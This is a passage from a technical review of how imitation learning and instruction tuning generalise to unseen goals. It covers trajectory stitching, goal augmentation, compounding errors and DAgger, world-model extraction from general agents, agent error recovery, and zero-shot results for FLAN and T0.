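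Decision Transformer struggled on these pairs, and so did RvS, a simpler method that imitates actions with an ordinary feed-forward network. Giving Decision Transformer ten times as much data, 10 million steps, improved its results on the ball mazes only a little, as the theory predicts. Adding layers had no visible effect, but this is weaker evidence because the standard network had only three layers of width 128 and saw only the last five steps. A language model is far larger and has been trained on a lot of text about moving things between places such as sinks and safes. The mazes also specify goals as positions or images, whereas the phrase "in the safe" stays the same whichever cup it refers to, which might make recombination easier. Direct experiments on language models are needed to show whether they recombine goals in this way.

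### Borrowing goals from other trajectories

If the trouble is a missing row, a developer can try to write the row. Ghugare and colleagues do this automatically with a method they call temporal data augmentation:

1. Sort all recorded states into groups of nearby states. They used between 20 and 80 groups, depending on the size of the maze.
2. Draw a training example in the usual way, with a state, an action and a goal that occurred later in the same trajectory.
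3. Half of the time, pick another recorded state from the same group as that goal. This state is a waypoint and may belong to a different trajectory.
4. Replace the goal with a state that came after the waypoint in the waypoint's own trajectory, and train on the action as before.

In the five-state example, the procedure might start with "in state 2, for goal 3, go up". State 3 also occurs in the other player's trajectory, where state 4 comes next. Replacing goal 3 with goal 4 gives "in state 2, for goal 4, go up", which is the missing row.

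The augmentation raised RvS's success rate on five of the six mazes, and by up to a factor of 2.5 across all ten environments. It also helped on most image-based tasks. In one of these tasks, two players each fetched one of two keys for a reward of 1, and the target at test time was a total reward of 2, which neither player had ever earned.

The method depends on knowing which states are interchangeable. Ghugare and colleagues show that one round of augmentation approximates one join between trajectories, as long as nearby states lead to the same later states with similar probability. Two points on either side of a wall break that condition, and the method can then label an action with a goal that the action doesn't help to reach. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem and instead gives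 the policy an estimate of the probability of success as an extra input. At test time, the policy receives the highest value that the data support. The paper reports better results than goal augmentation on the same stitching datasets, but the estimator must still generalise to states and goals that never occurred together.

*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) adds a training objective to behavioural cloning without changing the goals. The objective shapes how the network represents states, and the method needs neither value learning nor explicit planning.

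A developer could augment household trajectories too. Both groups of players at some point stand at the sink holding a clean cup. A program that recognised this could pair the cabinet players' opening commands with the goal "put a clean cup in the safe". This is easy in a text game with a known internal state, but it would be much harder to decide whether two half-finished tasks are interchangeable on the open web.

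### Stitching when routes never cross

The five-state argument relies on two trajectories passing through the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, object that this rarely happens outside toy problems. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. Trajectories also rarely meet when a language model's input is the whole history of commands and observations, because two players who reach the sink from different places have different histories. The network must then treat similar situations alike for value to pass between them, so even TD learning depends on generalisation.

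They compared TD learning with Monte Carlo learning to find out how much the TD update contributes. TD learning relies on the estimated value of the next step, whereas Monte Carlo learning moves the value of a step towards the total discounted reward that followed in the same trajectory. The conventional view was that Monte Carlo learning could not stitch, because it never uses an estimate from another trajectory.

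Their test is a grid on which an agent moves around, picks up boxes and puts them down on targets. Nothing can get stuck, and the goal is simply a picture of the final layout. They built two versions:

- In Quarters, training always moves boxes from one quarter of the board to a neighbouring quarter. The test moves them to the diagonally opposite quarter, so the starting and final layouts are familiar but the pairing is new.
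- In Few-to-Many, some boxes start on their targets during training. At the test none do, so an agent that has only ever had to move two boxes may have to move three. This resembles the five clean cups in the household game, since the goal demands more work than any training attempt.

Results on Quarters gave the conventional view some support. With one box on a 6×6 board, DQN, a standard TD method, solved nearly every training and test task, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse on the test tasks than in training. But DQN did worse as the number of boxes grew, and with four boxes it solved none of the test tasks. One cause was that the agent sometimes carried a box towards the final quarter before the others had reached the halfway quarter, which left the boxes in an arrangement that had never occurred in training.

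The results on Few-to-Many were different. When training required moving two of three boxes on a 5×5 board, most methods, including Monte Carlo ones, did nearly as well at the test as in training. DQN with TD updates had almost no gap between the two. The exception was the Monte Carlo version of DQN, which performed poorly overall, probably because it explored badly. Contrastive RL, a Monte Carlo method that learns to tell which goals were reached later in an attempt, still did well at moving four boxes after training to move only three.

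Bortkiewicz and colleagues then enlarged the critic, the network that estimates values. The small version had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the large one had two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each. The larger critic narrowed the gap between training and test for both TD and Monte Carlo methods, and its size mattered more than the choice of method. They suggest that stitching may come from scale, as generalisation does elsewhere in machine learning. However, they varied the size only in Few-to-Many, where a solution never has to pass through an unfamiliar arrangement of boxes, so it is unclear whether a larger critic would let the Monte Carlo methods generalise in Quarters, where the TD method had its clearest advantage.

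The finding also doesn't directly show that imitation can stitch. The agents learned values, chose actions according to those values and collected 500 million steps of their own experience. An instruction-tuned model copies actions from a fixed set of records and has no estimate of how good the alternatives are. But the result weakens one argument against supervised training. A Monte Carlo target is a number observed in the data, and fitting a network to such numbers is close to ordinary supervised prediction. If that can lead to stitching, then stitching doesn't depend on passing estimates from one state to the next. Ghugare and colleagues found no benefit from a deeper policy, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues found a large benefit from a bigger critic, but the two groups differed in the tasks, the data and what the network had to predict, so comparing their results can't establish whether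 scale helps an imitator.

### Goals outside the recorded region

Stitching deals with goals that appear in the data, but a goal can also lie somewhere no recorded attempt went. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, studied this case with agents that learned only from fixed recordings, without practice.

The first experiment used a point moving on a flat surface. The recorded goals lay mostly on the upper half of a circle with a radius of 10, and the test goals lay all around that circle and a second one with a radius of 20. Plain behavioural cloning of clean expert records generalised well to the test goals. The expert always moved straight towards the goal, and that rule works equally well in the lower half. Cloning noisy records from non-experts failed because the network also fitted the noise. When a value-based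 method designed to be pessimistic about actions missing from the data was trained on the clean expert records, the point stayed in the upper half.

Imitation can reach unseen goals, though without any guarantee, if the rule the network learns from the data is also correct beyond the data. This was true for the moving point but not in the five-state example, where "if the goal is 4, go right" fitted the data equally well and was wrong.

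Yang and colleagues went on to simulated robots that reach, push, slide and pick up objects. Nine tasks matched the training data. Another 17 moved the goal, the object's starting position or both to a part of the space that the recordings didn't cover. These are the average success rates:

| Training method | Matching tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% |
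| Imitation with relabelled goals | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| Standard value-based RL with relabelled goals | 44.6% | 23.7% |
| Pessimistic value-based RL with relabelled goals | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| GOAT, their own method (best version) | 91.2% | 70.9% |

Greater difficulty is unlikely to fully explain the lower success rates on unfamiliar tasks. Pushing an object around the left side of a table is roughly a mirror image of pushing it around the right side, yet after training on the right side only, cloning succeeded 78.9% of the time on the right and 20.9% on the left. GOAT succeeded 96.2% of the time on the right and 75.6% on the left.

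GOAT still imitates recorded actions, but it uses TD learning to estimate how much better each action is than what the policy would otherwise do. It then gives better actions more weight and discards the worst. Adding the extra weight for better actions to relabelled imitation, without yet discarding any, raised success on unfamiliar tasks from 28.8% to 53.1%, a larger gain than from any other component. The best results therefore came from supervised learning on actions selected and weighted using learned values. Ordinary instruction tuning selects actions only crudely, when developers discard failed attempts.

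Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy can fall short of an expert on new start-and-goal pairs. The bound is the sum of four terms: how badly the policy imitates its weighted data, how far those data fall short of the expert, how much the test pairs differ from the training pairs, and a sampling error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. More recordings from the same source reduce the sampling error but not the difference between the pairs. When the test and training pairs don't overlap at all, that difference pushes the bound above the worst possible shortfall, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Yang and colleagues thus reach the same conclusion as Ghugare and colleagues by a different argument.

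### World models in general agents

All of these results are about what training can produce. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start instead from an agent that already handles a wide range of goals. They prove that such an agent's policy contains a world model, by which they mean the approximate probability of each next state after each action.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can see the full state, and every state is reachable from every other. The policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every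 goal up to depth $n$ it must satisfy

$$P(\text{success}\mid\pi)\;\geq\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{success}\mid\pi')$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, for example, the agent achieves each goal at least 90% as often as the best possible policy would. This is a limit on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. The theorem then guarantees that someone who can observe the agent's choices can compute an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

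$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a cabinet's sticky door might open on 80% of pulls, and we might want to learn that number from the agent's choices alone. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can go to the sink first, then pull the door ten times and have it open at most $r$ times, or it can go to the desk first, then pull the door ten times and have it open more than $r$ times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only choose the likelier alternative, and its first move shows us which one it chose.

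We then repeat the question for each $r$ from 0 to 10. When $r$ is 7, the door has a 68% chance of opening more than seven times, so a perfect agent goes to the desk. When $r$ is 8, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most eight times, so the agent goes to the sink. The switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the error depends on $\delta$. Each pull counts as two steps and the opening move as one, so ten pulls make a goal of depth 21. When $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.13 for ten pulls and about 0.013 for a thousand.

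Deep goals are essential to this result. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that must be achieved in one action, even if its choices reveal no transition probabilities. It only needs to pick the action most likely to succeed, and that choice is the same whether the action works 60% or 90% of the time. Even with deep goals, an agent with some regret can misjudge the probability of a rare event by an amount that is large relative to that probability.

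Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on trajectories from a random policy, using longer trajectories to produce more capable agents. As the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$, the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the bound suggests. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the extraction still worked because average regret was low. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

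A language model doesn't fit the original assumptions very well, because it usually samples its commands at random and sees only part of the house. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to both cases and shows that it also holds for somewhat less general agents. Hidden information still limits what an observer can recover. If every state looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, so an observer could not infer them from its choices. The extension also shows that, oddly, the original proof's goals under partial observation only require judging which event is more likely when moving at random, not moving around intelligently.

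If no command in the household game can make a clean cup dirty again, the game breaks another of the theorem's assumptions, because the agent can't return to some states. The theorem then doesn't strictly cover the game, although a good household agent probably still needs to know what washing does.

### What the theorem implies for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a fine-tuned language model came close to the best possible success rate on all multi-step goals in some environment, including those missing from its training data. If the theorem's other conditions held, its choices would contain an accurate account of what each command does. This would favour the most ambitious of the three explanations, that the model has learned a procedure for finding commands that bring about a described outcome, but it would not establish it. The theorem concerns information that an observer could extract from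 the policy, and an enormous lookup table of correct choices would contain the same information. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the policy contains a model of the environment, not that it uses that model to plan.

The theorem also does not show that supervised training produces such an agent. It assumes broad competence, and the dispute is over whether fine-tuning on trajectories produces it. A model can reach the lowest instruction-tuning loss the data allow and still have high regret on other goals. One such policy in the five-state example fits every recorded action but never gets from state 2 to state 4.

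The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of fairly simple goals, so an agent that mastered just those would already hold enough information, in principle, to work out a good policy for any goal. A well-chosen set of training goals might therefore help an agent with many goals it wasn't trained on. However, this information is necessary for general competence but not sufficient. An outside program could extract the transition probabilities and plan with them, but the agent's own policy might still respond to an unfamiliar goal with useless commands.

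Because the theorem applies to the finished policy, it also can't show whether a model's knowledge came from pretraining or fine-tuning. It's more useful for ruling agents out. If a model's choices between bets imply that the sticky door opens half the time, when it opens on 80% of pulls, the model can't have low regret on long goals involving that door. A developer could find this out without giving the agent any new household tasks.

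## What changes when the model acts on its own outputs

An agent can also fail at a goal that was common in its training data. During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each command from a history produced by the recorded player. When the model acts as an agent, the history contains its own commands instead. If it picks up a plate by mistake, it has to choose its next command in a situation that may never occur in recordings of a competent player.

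If a model has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error at each step, its chance of getting through 50 steps is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, and its chance of getting through 100 is about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that an agent with per-step accuracy $p$ can complete about $\ln s/\ln p$ steps with probability $s$. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases the number of steps the agent has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects an error, but language agents can violate all three assumptions.

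### Where the square comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly errors can add up when a policy imitates an expert. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the situations that the expert reaches. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps and $\pi^*$ is the expert, then

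$$J(\pi)\leq J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. If one mistake makes every later step wrong, an agent with a 1% error rate takes, on average, about 11 wrong steps out of 50 and about 37 out of 100. A classifier with the same error rate would make about one mistake on 100 unrelated examples.

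Quadratic growth is a worst case, though *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems do reach it. Such growth requires costs to build up at every step. If a household task either succeeds or fails, its total cost can't exceed 1, and imitation errors add at most $T\varepsilon$ to the chance of failure.

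*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) is a newer analysis that is more favourable to imitation. It treats a whole trajectory as one training example. Suppose the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and training finds a policy that reproduces every recorded trajectory in full. The policy's chance of leaving the expert's path anywhere in a new trajectory then shrinks as the number of recordings grows, however long the trajectories are. If total reward has a fixed limit, longer tasks don't require more recordings.

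Their result applies to the logarithmic loss that instruction tuning uses, with one set of parameters for every step. It assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy. The number of recordings needed depends on how many other policies the network can represent, and a language model can represent an enormous number. Quadratic growth can return if the expert acts randomly and rewards build up at every step. Like other supervised guarantees, the result doesn't limit the error rate on an unseen goal.

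### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own trajectories.
2. Let the policy act and record every situation it reaches. The expert can take over some of the steps in early rounds, when the policy is still poor.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

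If the agent is holding a plate when it should be holding a cup, the expert might answer "put down the plate". An expert who never picks up the wrong object would never record that command.

DAgger replaces the $T^2\varepsilon$ in the bound with roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now measured in situations the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the worst mistake is opening the wrong cabinet, which wastes a command or two, $u$ is small. If the agent can smash the only cup, $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left in the task, and the bound is no better than before.

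DAgger needs an expert that is available throughout training, so a fixed set of recordings is not enough. This is easy to arrange when the expert is a stronger model. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a larger model to teach two smaller ones to fix software bugs. Control switched at random between teacher and student within each attempt, and the teacher supplied the target action at every turn. On 466 real software issues, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 22.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's successful trajectories and 27.3% after DAgger. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.8% after DAgger.

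Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices were from the teacher's in situations the student reached by itself. The gap narrowed and then widened as ordinary fine-tuning continued, but it stayed narrow with DAgger. Both methods used the same 2,338 training tasks, so DAgger's gain of four to six percentage points on new tasks did not come from new training goals. Drift therefore probably caused some of the failures after ordinary fine-tuning, although DAgger's more varied situations may also have made the students better at unfamiliar tasks.

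A language agent's situation includes everything in its input. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that drift can affect an agent's earlier thoughts and commands as well as the files it is editing. In its method, the student begins each attempt and the expert takes over at a random turn, continuing from the student's history.

### A guess that looks like knowledge

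A model that has learned its training records perfectly can still fail when it acts on its own outputs. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens when the expert who produced the records knew something they leave out. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that sees only the expert's actions and their results learns that each box is opened half of the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. So it opens a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is 50%.

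A variant with two doors shows how such a mistake can affect what the agent does next. A cup is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. The door hiding the cup is stiff and opens on half of all pulls, while the other door is locked. The expert knows where the cup is and pulls that door until it opens. A typical record is "pull left, nothing happens, pull left, the door opens", and the expert never switches doors in any record.

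A perfect clone chooses a door at random and then keeps pulling it. In half of all attempts the door is locked, so the clone never gets the cup. It still predicts the expert as well as any model could without knowing where the cup is.

The error is in what the clone's own pull implies. When the expert pulls left, the cup must be on the left. When the agent pulls left after a random choice, the pull carries no information about the cup. Let $\theta$ be the location of the cup, $a$ the pull and $o$ the result. The correct update is

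$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)$$

Dividing by the total for both doors makes the probabilities add up to 1. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention, an action whose cause lies outside the process that produced the records. Treating the pull as ordinary evidence would add a factor of $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have pulled that door. These are the resulting probabilities that the cup is on the left:

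| History | Own pull as evidence | Own pull as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pull left, before the result | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pull left, nothing happens | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pull left twice, nothing happens | 1 | 1/5 |

After one failed pull on the left door, the probability for that door is $(1/2\times1/2)/(1/2\times1/2+1/2\times1)=1/3$. The agent should now favour the right door by two to one, but the clone pulls left again.

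DAgger would help here, but more recordings from this expert would not. The cup is on the right in two thirds of the attempts where the agent has pulled left once without success, so the expert answers "pull right" in two thirds of them. Training on those answers gives the correct probabilities. Ortega and colleagues note the similarity to DAgger but distinguish the two problems. DAgger usually helps less as the student gets better at predicting the expert, but when the expert has knowledge hidden from the student, the corrections are necessary however good the student is.

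How much this matters for a language agent depends on who or what produced its training records. If another model produced them from the same goals and observations, it had no private information about the cup. Its own training may still have given it information the student lacks, such as the name of an obscure command, and the student could then learn to type guesses with the same confidence. Human demonstrators pose a greater risk if they could see a screen that the records describe only partly. Hindsight labels can also cause trouble. Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning on a desired outcome can imply false information about the hidden facts.

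The effect is small when observations reveal what the demonstrator knew. If the game replied "the left door is locked", even a crude agent would have a reason to switch doors. A pretrained model has also read about people trying another door, so it may do better than the perfect clone.

### When agents notice their mistakes

A history full of errors can make it harder for an agent to respond to feedback. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of making no errors over a whole run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

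They then edited the history to control how many of the earlier answers were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a fully correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models had the same problem. This resembles the two-door case because a page of wrong totals suggests a careless writer, and a model trained to continue text may continue as that writer would. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, so the classical account, in which errors lead to more errors, fits them less well.

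In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in more realistic tasks. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded attempts and checked whether the agent later fixed each one without help. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. The web agent used a different model and interface, so its lower rate doesn't show that web errors are harder to fix. The desktop rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

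Smaller models can be much worse at correcting their own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later corrected only 18.7% of its erroneous steps on two tool-use benchmarks, according to a model that judged the attempts. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none of them has a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. Repairing 55% of errors raises its chance of finishing with none unrepaired to about 80%, while repairing 18.7% raises it to only about 66%.

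Recovering from only some errors may not make an agent more likely to complete a task. In the attempts that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably also have errors that are easier to fix, so recovery may not account for the whole difference.

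Some mistakes have effects that are hard to undo with later commands. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's input and its environment at checkpoints, then lets the agent return to an earlier checkpoint with information about what it has already tried. This increased success rates on long tasks. The method works in an environment the developer controls, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

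### Learning from bad commands without a reward

Expert records rarely show what happens after a bad command. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collect this information without scoring the results or asking an expert for more labels. In each situation from the expert's records, the model proposes several other commands. A program executes each one and records the next observation.

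They use these observations in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the observation that follows each command, then undergoes ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's actions. In self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own commands with the result of the expert's and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's command. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

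| Test | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar setting | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar setting | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |

Both methods beat imitation on all eight benchmarks for each of the three models tested. Seeing the results of the commands seems important. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without trying alternatives, its WebShop score fell to 25.0%, well below plain imitation. In the terminal experiment described earlier, learning to predict observations made almost no difference to success straight after fine-tuning. The contrast may be partly because that training used only the recorded trajectories, whereas this method adds the consequences of the model's own bad choices.

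However, each branch ends after one command, so the model learns what a bad command does but gets no example of what to do next. It may therefore avoid more mistakes without becoming much better at repairing them.

In *LAM SIMULATOR*, Hoang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on its own attempts, keeping an attempt only if its final answer is correct and the agent fixed any tool error in its next action. The training loss contains no reward, but filtering by correct answers has much the same effect. The next-action rule also discards slower repairs, although the desktop agents in the study by Duan and colleagues typically needed two steps to repair an error.

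### Telling drift from failure on a new goal

Putting five clean cups on the desk takes about 35 commands, compared with seven for one cup. If every command carried the same 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, an agent would succeed 93% of the time with one cup and 70% with five. A drop of that size is therefore not evidence that the agent fails to generalise to longer goals.

Researchers can separate failures caused by an unseen goal from failures caused by drift by controlling the history, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. They could give the model an unseen goal and a correct history up to some step, check whether its next command makes progress, then repeat the test with familiar goals and with histories the model produced itself. If the model does worse on unseen goals even with correct histories, the new goals are causing failures. If it does equally well on both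 kinds of goal with correct histories but worse with its own, drift is causing them.

The correct history must not reveal the goal. If it ends with the agent carrying a clean cup to the safe and opening the door, the model can predict "put cup in safe" without using the goal. The test needs steps where different goals require different commands, for the same reason that a test of stitching does.

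The two failures can also combine. If an unfamiliar goal raises the chance of an unrecoverable error from 1% to 3% per step, success over 50 steps falls from 60% to 22%. A slight weakness on new goals can then look like a near-total inability to pursue them. Single-reply tests avoid most of this because no environment responds to the model's mistakes. Even there, each new token depends on the tokens the model has already produced.

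## Evidence from instruction tuning on single replies

The best-known early tests of instruction tuning on unseen tasks date from 2021 and used models that wrote a single reply. They measured zero-shot performance, where the prompt described the task but contained no worked examples.

### Holding out whole kinds of task

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters to produce FLAN. They sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Some templates reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

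To test a cluster, they removed all of its datasets from fine-tuning and trained a separate model on the rest. They also removed closely related clusters, so the model they tested on inference had no training on paraphrases. This is a stricter test than a new wording or object, and is closest to the new kind of outcome in the household example.

FLAN did better than GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when both worked zero-shot. For this comparison, Wei and colleagues used the instruction wording that had worked best on separate development data. But comparing FLAN with its own starting model says more about what fine-tuning added. These scores are percentages, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations:

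| Task | Pretrained model, no examples | Pretrained model, 5 or 10 examples in the prompt | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| Inference (ANLI, first round) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On translation, trivia and sentiment, a few examples in the prompt helped the pretrained model as much as fine-tuning on other tasks did. The model could evidently translate French already and only needed an indication that the task was translation. On story endings and inference, FLAN did better than the pretrained model even when the latter was given examples. Fine-tuning may have taught the model something new for these tasks, or it may have brought out an existing ability that five or ten examples did not.

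In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) held out four kinds of task and trained a single model, T0, on the rest. The held-out tasks were inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to and choosing between the senses of a word. T0 had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, yet it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

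More varied training helped both FLAN and T0. FLAN's average score on three held-out task clusters rose as Wei and colleagues increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, although adding sentiment analysis helped little. Extra wordings of the same tasks made almost no difference to FLAN but helped T0, whose median score rose on 8 of 11 datasets when Sanh and colleagues went from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7. They suspect that their prompts, written by 36 contributors, were more varied than FLAN's.

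The two projects got different results with smaller models. Instruction tuning improved FLAN's results on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but made them worse at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity. But T0's method helped at 3 billion parameters. T0 differed from FLAN in both pretraining and prompts, so the FLAN result doesn't establish a minimum size for instruction tuning in general.

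We would expect variety to help if the models were learning a general procedure for following instructions, but also if pretraining had already supplied the ability. In the second case, a model fine-tuned on few kinds of task might learn to treat every input as one of those tasks, and more variety would prevent this. Sanh and colleagues suspect that explicit practice during pretraining plays a large role in zero-shot generalisation. They point out that many websites list trivia questions with answers, which amount to training examples for question answering.

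### Whether the models learned to use instructions

Wei and colleagues tested whether instructions mattered during training by leaving them out. For example, the model saw "The dog runs." as its input and the French translation as its target. At test time it received normal instructions. Its average score on four held-out clusters was 37.3, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Putting the name of the task and dataset before each training input raised the average to 46.6. FLAN's success therefore came partly from the task descriptions, not only from training on many tasks.

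Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tried subtler changes. They used a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples, and kept 119 for testing. Their main model had 770 million parameters. They compared training on the original definitions with training on simplified ones. For a classification task, the simplified definition listed the possible labels without explaining them. For a task that required free text, it was empty.

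The models trained on simplified definitions did almost as well on unseen tasks as those trained on the originals. Kung and Peng also replaced the worked examples in the training prompts with ones that had the right format but incorrect answers. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Much of the apparent improvement came from learning which labels were valid. After training on one item per task, the model gave a valid label 97% of the time, up from 27%, and its accuracy on classification tasks rose from 12.8% to 43%. But guessing at random among the valid labels scored 42.6%. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than which labels were valid.

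However, these experiments don't show that the models ignored their goals. In the comparison of definitions, the prompts also contained two worked examples, both in training and at test time. A model could work out the task from those examples and have little need for the definition. Performance fell when Kung and Peng put wrong examples in the test prompts, so the models were using the examples. In a household task, removing "put a clean cup on the desk" from the prompt matters less if the prompt also shows two other people putting clean cups on desks.

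The definition mattered more to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 varied instructions. When Kung and Peng simplified the definitions at test time, its score on free-text tasks, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Its classification accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%. So the reliance on labels and format they found in a small model doesn't fully carry over to one with broader training. They did not test models above 7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree.

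### Training on replies alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on good replies without the instructions they answer. This method, called response tuning, raises $\log p_\theta(\text{response}\mid\text{empty input})$, whereas ordinary instruction tuning conditions the response on the instruction.

They used 1,030 training examples and two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters each. A language model then judged the results against those of the same model after normal instruction tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. Hewitt and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on a single narrow task, with its inputs included:

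| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Varied replies without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning trains a model on replies without their instructions, so the model must have learned to connect instructions with suitable replies during pretraining. However, some replies begin by repeating the question, which could reveal the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of their training replies did this. When they removed the repetition, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%.

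They also tested the connection directly. For two instruction–response pairs $(x,r)$ and $(x',r')$, they checked how often a model satisfied

$$p_\theta(r\mid x)>p_\theta(r'\mid x)$$

A model that ignored the instruction would favour the matching reply half of the time. Llama-2 favoured it 80.4% of the time before any fine-tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. Before tuning, it could already match replies to instructions, but it rarely produced a suitable reply because it gave a higher probability to other kinds of text.

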